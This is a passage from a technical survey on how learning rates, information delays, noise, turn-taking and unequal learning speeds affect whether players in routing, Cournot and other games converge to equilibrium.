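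Equal roads only produce the two-day cycle. Unequal roads also start with a two-day cycle above the threshold, but as a rises further, longer cycles appear and then chaos. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any unequal split, a large enough value of a produces cycles of every length. There is then also an uncountable set of starting points where traffic patterns that begin at any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again.

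Even then, the average share on the first road converges exactly to b. Each day the logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − b). Since the odds stay within bounds, the daily differences x − b must average to zero over time.

The average cost doesn't return to its equilibrium value. Chotibut and colleagues show that, relative to the optimum, it equals

1 + (variance of x)/(b(1 − b)).

Someone who looked only at average traffic on each road would conclude that the drivers had learned the equilibrium, even if one road or another was jammed every morning.

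The drivers in this model all start out alike and learn at the same rate. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) allow any mixture of learning rates and initial habits, and prove that fast learning still leads to chaos when the two roads have different costs. Average use of each road still converges to its equilibrium level, although an individual driver's average behavior may not. The average cost is again higher than in equilibrium, but in their simulations it was sometimes lower under chaos than in a regular cycle.

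A minority of fast learners can prevent convergence. On two equal roads with p = 1, if all the drivers are close to indifferent, stability depends on their average effective rate. Suppose nine in ten drivers have a rate of 0.5 and the rest have a rate of 40. The average is 4.45, above the threshold of 4, even though most drivers learn at an eighth of the threshold.

### Would drivers choose a stable rate?

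Piliouras and colleagues doubt that independent drivers could find a suitable rate. The fastest ε is about 2ᵖ/(pNᵖ), so to calculate it, drivers would need to know the total traffic and how steeply delays rise with it. They also argue that selfish drivers respond to the delays they experience and don't coordinate on a learning rate. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) similarly argues that small learning rates suit a designer who wants a stable system, but that selfish players care more about short-term rewards and so adapt more aggressively, especially as delays get worse.

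The standard reply is that small or shrinking learning rates converge, as Bielawski and colleagues themselves acknowledge. For any given amount of traffic, a small enough ε brings *a* below the threshold. The result of Chotibut and colleagues is also correct, but they fix ε and let traffic grow, so any ε eventually becomes too large.

Which one matters in practice depends on how drivers respond to delays. If every extra minute has the same effect on a driver's choice, a rises with traffic, but it doesn't if drivers respond to percentage differences in travel time. The proofs can't show which of these is true, because that depends on human behavior.

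Chotibut and colleagues also argue that shrinking the learning rate over time may not prevent chaos. If ε falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of days, traffic that grows like √n can keep the system chaotic forever. They call this growth slow, but it means a hundredfold increase in traffic over 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The argument is stronger for steep costs, because with p = 4 traffic would only have to triple over the same period to keep a at its original level.

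They also object that guarantees for shrinking rates can take too long to become useful. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that with m roads, the time needed for a meaningful guarantee grows at least as fast as m²ᵖ. With p = 4, going from two roads to four multiplies this lower bound by 256. But these are worst-case guarantees, and learning can be much faster. On two equal roads, drivers with a well-chosen constant rate get close to equilibrium within a day or two.

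As practical evidence, Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo and others in which 20 devices choose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related method failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choices. However, Appavoo and colleagues attributed this kind of failure mainly to learning that stabilised too slowly, so the simulations are poor evidence that players adapt too aggressively.

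I find the objection most convincing where nobody oversees the players.

An engineer who sets the learning rate for a fleet of navigation programs can measure how strongly traffic responds and adjust the rate without knowing N or p in advance, but a single driver can't adjust everyone else's rate.

### Old information

So far the players have known what everyone did in the previous round. Real traffic reports and sales figures are often older than that. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) describes how computers that choose their own routes through a network converge to equilibrium when their information about costs is up to date, but can oscillate when it is stale. Fischer and Vöcking have also studied routing with stale information.

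The effect is easy to calculate for the two equal roads. Let c = ap/2ᵖ, the fraction of a small error that drivers with current information would remove in one day. If their information is k days older than that, the error follows

new error = current error − c × (error k days ago).

Drivers keep correcting an imbalance for k days after it has gone, so they overshoot unless each correction is small. The errors shrink to zero only if c is below 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)).

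| Extra delay k, in days | Threshold for c | Length of the cycle at the threshold, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 |

One extra day of delay halves the threshold, and ten days divide it by about 13. Delay also limits how fast players can learn. With current information, the best rate removes almost all of a small error in one day. With one extra day of delay, the best c is only 1/4, and the error roughly halves each day.

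When at least four Cournot firms see their rivals' outputs one round late, the threshold also falls, from 4/(n + 1) to 2/(n − 1). For ten firms, it falls from 0.36 to 0.22. *Dynamics of a discrete-time mixed oligopoly Cournot-type model with three time delays* (2023) analyses a market with one public firm and n private ones. There, too, stability depends on the number of firms, the adjustment rate and the delays together, so a rate that is safe for one delay may not be safe for another.

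### Noise

A learning rate well below the threshold can still be too high if the players' information is noisy. Suppose that a player's true best response stays fixed, but the player observes it with a random error of variance σ² in each round. If the errors are independent, the variance V of the player's strategy settles where

V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(2 − η).

The player needs about 1/η rounds to get most of the way to a new best response. At η = 0.1 that is about 10 rounds, and the typical error is 0.23σ. At η = 0.01 it is about 100 rounds, and the typical error is 0.07σ. Learning ten times more slowly therefore makes the player only about three times more accurate.

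Noise makes players' actions vary more when the learning rate is near the stability threshold. Suppose ten Cournot firms all make the same random error of variance σ² in estimating their best responses, perhaps because they read the same faulty forecast. At a rate of 1/3, which converges fastest, the variance of each firm's output is 0.36σ². At half the threshold, about 0.18, it is 0.033σ². The lower rate cuts the variance by a factor of 11 but less than doubles the time needed to halve an error.

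If conditions never change, the players can start with a high learning rate and gradually reduce it. Chasnov and colleagues prove that once noisy gradient learners get near a stable equilibrium, they stay near it with high probability, provided their learning rates are already small and keep shrinking at a suitable speed.

Shrinking rates work badly if the equilibrium itself keeps moving. When the best response moves by v in each round, a player with a constant rate ends up lagging behind it by v/η. A lower η reduces the noise but increases the lag. For small η, the mean squared error is about

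v²/η² + ησ²/2,

which is smallest at η = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). If the best response moves by one hundredth of σ per round, for example, the best rate is about 0.07. If this is above the stability threshold, the players can't follow the changes that closely with these rules.

### Setting the rate in practice

For a game with a known model, the calculation takes a few steps:

1. Find the equilibrium and the eigenvalues of the limiting equation there. If any real part is positive, lowering η won't make play settle.
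2. If all the real parts are negative, compute 2r/(r² + w²) for each eigenvalue. The smallest result is the threshold.
3. Start at half the threshold or less. Recalculate it for the oldest information that players might use and the largest number of players who might join.
4. If play is noisy, lower η until the remaining variation is acceptable, but allow for how fast conditions change.
5. Try starts far from equilibrium, since the threshold covers only small disturbances.

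Someone without a model of the game can find the threshold by running a trial at a low rate. In the Cournot market, if each change in total output is r times the previous one, the threshold is 2η/(1 − r). With ten firms and η = 0.05, r is 0.725, which gives the correct value of 0.364 without anyone needing to know the number of firms. When play is noisy, the correlation between total output in successive rounds can replace r. This shortcut works only if errors shrink without rotating and information is current.

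Another option is to lower the rate whenever oscillations appear. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes this approach in a model that repeatedly simulated traffic and moved a percentage of drivers onto faster routes. If one of two similar routes was slower, all the re-routed drivers moved to the other, which then became the slower one. Each driver's view of travel times already included a random distortion of up to 30%, but this couldn't stop the oscillation once the routes' travel times differed by more than 30%. When an oscillation became obvious, the modellers replaced the latest set of travel plans with one made using a lower re-routing percentage.

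Different problems call for different changes:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Play jumps from one side of its average to the other every round, and the jumps don't fade | η is too high | Halve η |
| Play swings back and forth over six, ten or more rounds | Old information | Get newer information or lower η |
| Play moves steadily in one direction, and players could still gain a lot by switching | η is too low | Double η, if that is still below the threshold |
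| Halving η makes each cycle take twice as many rounds but doesn't shrink it | The game itself produces cycles | Change the learning rule |

A learning rate that is too low is easy to miss, because play can look settled long before it is. When ten Cournot firms use η = 0.01, the error in total output falls by 94% in 50 rounds, so the price is close to equilibrium. But the differences between the firms' outputs have shrunk by only 22%, and firms that started with too much or too little output are still far from their best responses.

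## Taking turns, waiting or forecasting instead of taking smaller steps

Ten firms in Cournot's model don't settle if they all make full best responses in the same round, but they reach equilibrium if they do so one at a time. So players don't always need small steps to keep their changes from interfering with each other. They can also change when they move or what they respond to.

### Taking turns

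*Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2021) defines turn-taking alongside simultaneous and partial best response. In turn-taking, the players rotate, and exactly one moves all the way to its best response in each round.

If players take turns switching to actions that benefit them, play in a potential game with a finite number of actions must end at an equilibrium. Each switch raises the potential by the amount the player gains, and no interaction term reduces the rise because nobody else has moved. Play can't return to an earlier combination of actions, since the potential was lower there. There are only finitely many combinations, so the switches must stop, and they stop only where no player can gain by moving alone. This is a *pure equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

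The argument doesn't limit how many moves this takes. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs games in which all players receive the same payoff, but the number of moves from some starting points can grow exponentially with the size of the game. The games also have a much better outcome, but reaching it requires two particular players to switch together. Neither gains by switching alone, so players who take turns never reach it from those starting points. If each player allows for a tiny chance that the others will make a mistake, the two players switch, and everyone reaches equilibrium in a reasonable number of moves.

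Taking turns is also slow because only one player moves at a time. Ten Cournot firms that take turns need about 28 rounds, with one update in each, to halve their distance from equilibrium in the long run. If they all update at once, using the learning rate that converges fastest, they need about four rounds and 40 updates. But firms that take turns don't need to know the right learning rate or how many firms there are.

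Players who take turns need a shared schedule or a coordinator to know whose turn it is, although players who don't affect each other's incentives can safely move at the same time. The order can also decide the outcome. If the players of the matching game start at 0.9 and 0.2 and make full responses, they end up at (B, B) when player 1 goes first and at (A, A) when player 2 does. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) recounts a similar result for two-player potential games with random payoffs, where the first mover effectively determines which equilibrium the players reach.

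Outside potential games, the order in which players move can determine whether play settles. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, draw every payoff independently at random. When players move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. When the next player to move is picked at random and there are more than two players, they reach a pure equilibrium in almost every large game that has one. A fixed rotation can trap players in a loop that they would eventually leave if they moved in random order, provided the loop has an exit.

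### Waiting at random

Players can get most of the benefit of turns without agreeing on an order. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) defines *best response with inertia*, in which each player independently switches to its best response with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its last action. If this probability is q for all n players, the chance that nobody revises in a given round is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one player does is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. In the remaining rounds, two or more players revise together.

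| Players | q | Nobody revises | Exactly one | Two or more | Collisions as a share of rounds with any revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 35% | 39% | 26% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 90% | 9% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |

In larger groups, the result depends mainly on nq, the average number of players who revise per round. Limiting collisions to about one active round in twenty requires an nq of about 0.1, so nobody revises in about nine rounds out of ten.

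On average, a player with inertia moves a fraction q of the way to its best response, as in partial best response with η = q. In a two-player game with finitely many actions, the expected payoff after one round is also the same. But in any one round, a player with inertia either moves all the way there or doesn't move, which can help or hurt.

Inertia helps in the matching game when player 1 starts at A and player 2 at B, a start from which partial best response never gets them to coordinate. They match as soon as exactly one of them revises, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q) in each round. That is 18% at q = 0.1 and 50% at q = 0.5, so a very small q only makes them slower to match.

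In Cournot's market the jumps are a disadvantage. Suppose ten firms all sell too little by the same amount. If one revises, the error in total output shrinks by 55%, but if four revise together, they overshoot and leave an error 20% larger than the original. At q = 0.1, four or more firms revise together in only about 1.3% of rounds.

The potential gives a general limit. Let Δᵢ be the distance from firm i's output to its best response. A full response by firm i alone raises the potential by Δᵢ², and when two firms respond together, their interaction subtracts ΔᵢΔⱼ. The expected change in one round is therefore

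q × (sum of Δᵢ² over firms) − q² × (sum of ΔᵢΔⱼ over pairs).

This is positive out of equilibrium whenever q is below 2/(n − 1), which is 0.22 for ten firms. The corresponding limit for partial best response is 4/(n + 1), or 0.36. When q and η are small and equal, inertia raises the potential only half as fast as partial best response does, because the potential rises fastest at the start of a move towards a best response and levels off near the end, which a small step doesn't reach.

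On a network, the number of players who affect each other matters more than the total number of players. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (2016) bounds the time to reach equilibrium in terms of the revision probability, the potential and how many neighbours the players have.

Inertia also works in some games without a potential. A game is *weakly acyclic* if, from every combination of actions, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to a pure equilibrium. With inertia, there is always some chance that the players follow such a sequence, each revising in turn while the others wait. This chance keeps recurring, so they eventually reach an equilibrium.

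In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) show how common such games are. As the number of actions grows, inertia fails in at most about 1.3% of three-player games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties, and in at most about 0.002% of such games with four players. Almost no large two-player games of this kind are weakly acyclic, but Johnston and colleagues recount that almost all of them become so if players may switch to any better action instead of only the best one.

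*Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) describes a rule that uses this freedom. A player who isn't best responding picks at random from its current action and all better ones. Such rules still fail in games where no path of single improvements leads to an equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

### Holding still while gathering data

A player who can't see its opponents has to work out its best response from its own results, which are hard to interpret if the opponents keep changing. Leslie and Collins dealt with this by making strategies change more slowly than payoff estimates. Players can also keep their strategies fixed for a long block of rounds, update once, and repeat.

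In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026) study this in a version of Cournot's market where prices adjust gradually. The firms don't know how the price is set and may not know that they have rivals. During a block, each firm uses a fixed rule to set its output based on the current price, plus a little random variation. It then estimates how the price responds to its output, using only data from the latest block, and adopts the rule that would be best if it were alone in that market.

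The firm's model of the market wrongly leaves out the rivals. But while the rivals' rules are fixed, their combined effect is a stable part of how the price behaves, so the firm's estimates include it. The firm therefore ends up with an approximate best response to the rivals' previous rules. Chu and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, play converges to equilibrium if exact, simultaneous best responses would bring the players closer to it by at least a fixed factor each time.

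This method is very slow. In Chu and colleagues' experiments with two firms, an exact best response would have cut the distance from equilibrium by more than 40% per update, so ten updates would have removed over 99% of it. The simulated firms made 130 updates over about 720 million periods, because the blocks have to keep growing to make the estimates more accurate. The remaining error shrinks roughly like t^(−1/4), where t is the number of periods, so halving it takes 16 times as long. When the firms could see total market output, they got within 1% of equilibrium about six times faster.

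Long blocks give players better information but don't prevent overshooting, so some markets need partial steps as well. In an example with four firms, small errors grow by about 12% per update when the firms respond fully, and all 200 simulated runs ended in a cycle between two points. The cycle suggests that the growing error changes sign at each update. If so, moving only 90% of the way to the new rule would make the error shrink by about 10% each time.

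The random variation in output matters too. Wu and colleagues give an example of two firms that are unsure whether the price is 2 minus total output or 4 minus three times total output. If they think the two are equally likely, each sells 0.5. The price is then 1 under either formula, so the firms never find out that the first one is correct. (They don't suffer for it. In this example they happen to split the monopoly output, and each earns 0.5 instead of the 0.44 it would earn in equilibrium.)

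### Responding to a forecast

A player can respond to a prediction of the opponent's next strategy instead of waiting for the opponent to stop moving. *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games* (Song, Wang and Zhang, 2019) presents a method in which each player first predicts the opponent's next strategy by adding a gradient step of size γ to the opponent's current strategy. The player then takes its own gradient step of size η, using the gradient it would face against the predicted strategy.

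In the zero-sum xy game from earlier, the updates become

new x = x + η(y − γx) and new y = y − η(x + γy).

The squared distance from equilibrium is multiplied in each round by

(1 − ηγ)² + η².

Without forecasting, γ is zero and the players spiral outwards as before. With γ = η = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, so the distance halves about every 139 rounds instead of doubling.

A forecast has to reach slightly more than half a step ahead to have this effect. That fits the correction from Rosca and colleagues, in which players who move simultaneously are on average half a step behind. If only one player forecasts, the forecast has to reach more than a full step ahead.

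Song and colleagues prove convergence for learning rates that are not infinitely small. Their theorems cover all games with two players and two actions each, as well as zero-sum games and some others with any number of actions. Both γ and η must be below 1 divided by the sum of the two players' payoff ranges. In matching pennies, where each player's payoff ranges from −1 to 1, that limit is 1/4. It cannot be any higher when γ and η are equal, because at 1/4 the players circle the equilibrium without getting any closer.

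The stated conditions aren't quite enough when γ is much smaller than η. For example, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 are both well below 1/4, but near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the squared distance from it still grows by about 13% per round. Setting γ equal to η is safer.

The method also requires a lot of information. Each player must know the opponent's current strategy and slope, which usually means knowing the opponent's payoffs. *Optimistic gradient* methods avoid this by assuming that a player's own slope will change by as much as it just did:

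new strategy = old strategy + η × (2 × current slope − previous slope).

In the xy game, players who use this rule converge for any η below 1/√3, or about 0.577. They converge fastest at η = 0.5, where the distance eventually shrinks by about 29% per round. Very small steps are a poor choice here, because at η = 0.1 the players need about 137 rounds to halve the distance.

### Testing the 1/√3 threshold

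The same threshold appears in a method where nobody chooses a learning rate. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies a form of regret matching⁺ for two-player zero-sum games in which each player adjusts its running total for each action before playing, assuming the last round's payoffs will recur.

As before, larger totals mean smaller steps, so their size acts as the inverse of a learning rate. Li and Huang prove that the totals stop growing at some finite size. They also show that a typical mixed equilibrium attracts nearby play only if the resulting effective step is below 1/√3 when the players move at the same time, or below 2/3 when they take turns. Both limits are measured relative to how strongly the players affect each other's payoffs, so they can be compared with η in the xy game.

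Of 240 random games with 3 to 50 actions per player, 163 had a unique mixed equilibrium of the kind the theory covers. The effective step settled below the threshold in all 163. To see what happens above the threshold, Li and Huang took runs that had converged, rescaled the totals to set the effective step to a chosen value, and moved play slightly away from equilibrium.

With simultaneous moves, players moved away from the equilibrium in all 860 trials at steps from 0.60 to 1.20. They did not do so in any of the 287 trials at 0.50 and 0.55, or in any of the 172 trials that kept their original step. The threshold of 0.577 lies between the trials at 0.55 and those at 0.60. In a separate test with steps from 0.60 to 0.65, players always left the equilibrium when they moved simultaneously and never did when they took turns. At steps of 0.70 and above, they always left in both cases.

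Runs that left the equilibrium usually returned to it. At each step size above the threshold, at least 70% of the simultaneous runs had converged again by the end. Players who move away from equilibrium build up larger totals, which reduce their effective step until it is stable. Someone using an ordinary gradient method with a fixed learning rate would have to reduce the step by hand.

The method is convenient but slower, typically converging at 72% of the rate of an optimistic gradient method whose learning rate Li and Huang had tuned separately for each game. In games with 50 actions, each round also took about six times as long to compute as the standard step that keeps gradient players' probabilities valid. Forecasting worked well with taking turns, which typically made convergence 1.65 times as fast per round in games where Li and Huang could measure both.

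### When full responses at once are good enough

Some groups of players don't need any of these precautions. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study random potential games in which all players make full best responses in every round. In these games, each combination of actions has its own randomly drawn payoff, which all the players share.

With two players, this almost always ends in a cycle. Player 1's action in round 1 responds to player 2's starting action, player 2's action in round 2 responds to that, and so on. A separate chain begins with player 2's response to player 1's starting action. Simultaneous play is therefore two turn-taking processes running at once, and each one raises the potential until it reaches a pure equilibrium.

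But the two chains usually reach different equilibria. If one chain reaches (a, b′) and the other reaches (a′, b), the players alternate between (a, b) and (a′, b′), as they do in the matching game at η = 1. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that when there are enough actions, players enter such a cycle within about 10 rounds with at least 95% probability.

A little inertia is enough to get them out. If only one player revises, the pair reaches one of the two equilibria. When each revises with probability one half, exactly one player revises in half of all rounds.

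With three players, each response depends on two opponents, and play no longer splits into separate chains. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof for this case, but they simulated games with three players and 50 or 100 actions each, and with four players and 50 actions each. They ran 1,000 games at each of several levels of correlation between the players' payoffs. When the correlation was high, the players nearly always reached a pure equilibrium. In the three-player games with 50 actions, they did so in under 100 rounds at correlations of 0.9 and above.

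A common gradient method took about a thousand times as long in those games. It reached equilibria with slightly higher payoffs, but players earned much less while learning, so small steps were the worse choice for players who care about those earnings.

The result depends on the payoffs being random. Knowing one action's payoff then doesn't help predict the payoffs of others, so the players' responses scatter, whereas Cournot's firms all move in the same direction. Wu and colleagues list potential games among those in which simultaneous full responses converge. The responses do converge in their two-firm example, but not in Cournot's market with four or more firms, which is also a potential game.

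Players who don't know which situation they are in can start with full responses, then switch to taking turns, waiting or using smaller steps if a combination of actions comes back after a change. If each player's response depends only on the last round and involves no chance, that combination will keep coming back forever.

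## When players learn at different rates

When two players have similarly small learning rates, each changes little in one round. But over the many rounds one player needs to learn anything, the other changes about as much. A player can treat its opponent as fixed over that time only if the opponent learns much more slowly. This condition is called *timescale separation*, and it depends on the ratio of the two learning rates, not on their size.

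If both firms in a Cournot duopoly use partial best response at the same rate, then from almost any start, firm 2's distance from its current best response ends up half as large as firm 1's distance from equilibrium, however small the rate is. If firm 1 learns a tenth as fast as firm 2, firm 2's distance falls to 4% of firm 1's, and if firm 1 learns a hundredth as fast, to 0.4%. The 4% is the same whether firms 1 and 2 learn at rates of 0.01 and 0.1 or 0.001 and 0.01, because dividing both rates by ten slows both firms equally.

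### Borkar's theorem

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the standard theorem on this, which he published in 1997. Let x be the fast player's strategy and y the slow player's. In round n they update by

new x = x + aₙ(h(x, y) + noise),

new y = y + bₙ(g(x, y) + noise),

where h and g are the update directions. The theorem has six conditions:

1. Both h and g are Lipschitz.
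2. The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squared size of x and y.
3. Both players' learning rates meet the usual conditions, an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and the ratio bₙ/aₙ goes to zero.
4. Both x and y stay bounded.
5. If y were frozen, the equation dx/ds = h(x, y) would take the fast player from any start to a single stable point r(y), and r is Lipschitz.
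6. The equation dy/ds = g(r(y), y) takes the slow player from any start to a single stable point y*.

With probability one, y then converges to y* and x converges to r(y*).

Over a stretch of rounds in which the fast player's learning rates add up to 1, the slow player's add up to only about bₙ/aₙ. The slow player therefore hardly moves, and the fast player approaches r(y) as if y were fixed. Over a much longer stretch, in which the slow player's rates add up to 1, the fast player stays close to r(y), so r(y) can replace x in the slow player's update. In Borkar's terms, the fast player sees the slow one as "quasi-static", and the slow player sees the fast one as "quasi-equilibrated".

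The fourth condition holds automatically for probabilities but usually needs its own proof for other quantities. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for a class of noisy algorithms by showing that the largest slow value so far limits the size of the fast one. The fifth condition rules out exact best responses that jump. Smoothed best responses satisfy it in two-player games, because a player who keeps moving part of the way towards a fixed target always converges to it.

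Borkar shows that if the fast player never settles, the slow player responds to the fast player's long-run average behavior. The same y can have several such averages, and then the theory gives only a set of directions the slow player might move in.

Borkar's theorem describes only the limit. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves that, in a related algorithm, the fast variable also stays close to its moving target over finite times with high probability.

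### Only the fast player faces a fixed opponent

Suppose firm 1 learns slowly and starts from zero, while firm 2 learns fast. Firm 2 soon sells 6, which makes firm 1's best response 3. If firm 2 stayed at 6, firm 1 would stop at 3 and earn 9. But firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for every unit firm 1 adds, so firm 1's best response rises as firm 1 grows. Each firm ends up selling 4 and earning 16.

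Firm 2 was right to treat firm 1 as fixed, since its own output was always close to the best response to firm 1's actual output. Although firm 1 had the small learning rate, it was wrong about where its own learning would lead. Firm 2's output hardly changed in any single round, but by the time firm 1's output had changed noticeably, firm 2 had already reacted.

The mistake helped firm 1, but a slow player can also settle at its worst response to the other player's choice. Suppose the slow player chooses a number y and earns y²/2 − 2xy, while the fast player chooses x and earns −(x − y)²/2, so it copies y. The slow player's slope is y − 2x, which becomes −y once the fast player has caught up, so gradient ascent takes both x and y to zero. If x stayed at zero, the slow player would gain y²/2 by moving in either direction, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium. The slow player stays there because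 the fast player copies any move, after which the slow player would earn −1.5y².

Chasnov and colleagues warn that players who learn at very different rates can converge to points like this. In this example, solutions of the limiting equation settle at zero only if the player choosing x learns faster than the player choosing y, and they move away from zero if the player choosing x learns more slowly.

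### Naive slow players and leaders

The slow player in these examples is *naive*: it follows the slope of its own payoff with the opponent held fixed. A *leader* also counts the opponent's reaction. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study leaders who learn more slowly than their followers. If u is the slow player's payoff and v the fast player's, the two kinds of slow player use these slopes:

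naive: ∂u/∂y

leader: ∂u/∂y + r′(y) × ∂u/∂x, where r′(y) = −(∂²v/∂x∂y) / (∂²v/∂x²).

The factor r′(y) is the rate at which the follower's best response changes with the leader's strategy. In Cournot's market it is −1/2. The table shows both slopes for firm 1 after firm 2 has responded.

| Firm 1's output | Firm 2's response | Naive slope | Leader's slope | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
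| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 18 |

A naive firm stops raising its output at 4, but a leader continues to 6, which pushes its rival's output down to 3. The leader then earns 18 and the rival earns 9. This outcome is the *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader does as well as it can given that the follower will best-respond.

Fiez and colleagues simulated a similar market with noisy gradients, where price is 100 minus total output and the firms' unit costs are 5 and 2. Naive firms with equal learning rates converged to outputs of 30.67 and 33.67. When firm 1 led and learned more slowly, they converged to 46 and 26. The model's formulas imply that leading raises firm 1's profit from about 940 to 1,058 and cuts firm 2's from about 1,133 to 676.

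Learning slowly doesn't by itself make a firm a leader. A naive player stops only where its own slope is zero, whatever its learning rate, so unequal rates can't create new resting points. A slow player does stay near its starting position for longer, though. If naive firm 1 starts at 6 and learns at a rate of 0.01 against a fast rival, it takes about 92 rounds to lose half of its extra output, and it earns more than 16 all that time. If it starts at zero, its profits stay low for just as long.

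A leader also needs more information, because r′(y) depends on the follower's payoffs. And both firms may want to lead. If each uses the leader's slope in Cournot's market, expecting the other to act as the follower, each ends up selling 4.8 and earning only 11.52.

In zero-sum games and games with a common payoff, naive players and leaders use the same slope. Once the follower has reached a best response inside its range, a small change in x doesn't affect the follower's payoff. It doesn't affect the slow player's payoff either, so the extra term in the leader's slope is zero.

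### A separate rate for each player

This helps explain a result about Leslie and Collins's second algorithm, which, unlike their first, gives each player its own rate for changing strategies. The ratio of any two players' rates goes to zero or infinity, and all the payoff estimates still change faster than any strategy.

With two players, the slow player's strategy then follows

dy/ds = smoothed best response to r(y) − y,

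where r(y) is the fast player's smoothed best response. Leslie and Collins prove that play converges with probability one to the set of smoothed equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and two-player common-payoff games. Their proof uses a function that rises along the slow player's path until it reaches an equilibrium. The function is the slow player's payoff after the fast player has responded, adjusted for both players' smoothing penalties. A naive slow player therefore climbs the payoff that a leader would climb.

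The algorithm also converges in Shapley's and Jordan's games, where players with equal rates can cycle forever. In Jordan's game, suppose player 1 is the slowest and shows heads more than half the time. Player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, settles on mostly tails, and player 2 copies player 3. Player 1 wants to match player 2, so its probability of heads falls towards one half. If that probability starts below one half, it rises for the same reason. The players don't cycle because only player 1's probability changes slowly, and a single number can't go round in a circle. Leslie and Collins note that the players can have any order of speeds.

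In Shapley's game the slow player has three actions, so its strategy moves in a plane and could cycle. Leslie and Collins show that, with entropy smoothing, the slow player's equation shrinks every area in that plane. This rules out a cycle, because the area enclosed by a cycle would stay the same size.

Each player's response turns a small deviation from the equilibrium by a third of a full circle. After the fast player responds to the slow one and the slow player responds in turn, the deviation has turned by two thirds of a circle, so it partly cancels the original. With smoothing β, the slow player's eigenvalues at the equilibrium have real part −1 − 1/(18β²), which is negative for every β, so small deviations shrink. With equal rates, the largest real part is positive when β is small, so they can grow.

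The first algorithm covers common-payoff games with three or more players, but the convergence proof doesn't extend to them. If one slow player keeps its strategy fixed, the faster players may have several equilibria among themselves, and Borkar's fifth condition fails.

### The price of unequal rates

Leslie and Collins let the ratios between the players' learning rates grow without limit, but fixed ratios can be enough if all the rates are small. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium of Shapley's game becomes stable in the limiting equation once one player learns about 12 times as fast as the other. In Jordan's game, a ratio of about 10 between each player and the next is enough, so the fastest player learns about 100 times as fast as the slowest.

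When players learn at different rates, the slowest one limits how fast they all approach equilibrium. If Cournot's two firms both learn at a rate of 0.1, their distance from equilibrium halves every 14 rounds in the long run. If one firm learns at 0.01 instead, halving the distance takes about 95 rounds.

But slowing one player down can also let the other speed up. In smoothed matching pennies with β = 0.1, players with equal rates need about 139 rounds to halve a small deviation from equilibrium, even at their best rate, about 0.01. If Column instead makes a full response every round and Row's rate is 0.0025, a small deviation halves about every round. Row's slowness matters far from equilibrium, where Row takes about 230 rounds to go from playing heads 90% of the time to playing it about half the time.

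Someone also has to decide which player will learn slowly. This is easy when one designer controls all the learners. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) applies Borkar's theorem to generative adversarial networks, where the person training the two networks can set both rates. Independent players have no such designer, and Fiez and colleagues leave open how such players would decide who leads.

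Leslie and Collins suggest that each player draw a random number ρ between 0.5 and 1 and use the learning rate n^(−ρ) in round n. Two players almost never draw the same number, so one player's rate eventually becomes much smaller than the other's, without any communication between them. Each player must still estimate payoffs faster than it changes its own strategy.

Drawing the exponents at random can take a very long time to separate the players' learning rates. If two players draw 0.7 and 0.8, the ratio of their rates after n rounds is n^0.1, so it takes ten billion rounds for one to learn ten times as fast as the other.

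### Learning fast when losing

Players can also change their learning rates during play. Bowling and Veloso's *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2001) gives the rule "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning". A player is winning if its current strategy earns more than its equilibrium strategy would against the same opponent.

In matching pennies, as Chasnov and colleagues point out, fixed unequal learning rates only stretch the path of gradient players. If Row always learns four times as fast as Column, their strategies trace an ellipse instead of a circle and get no closer to equilibrium.

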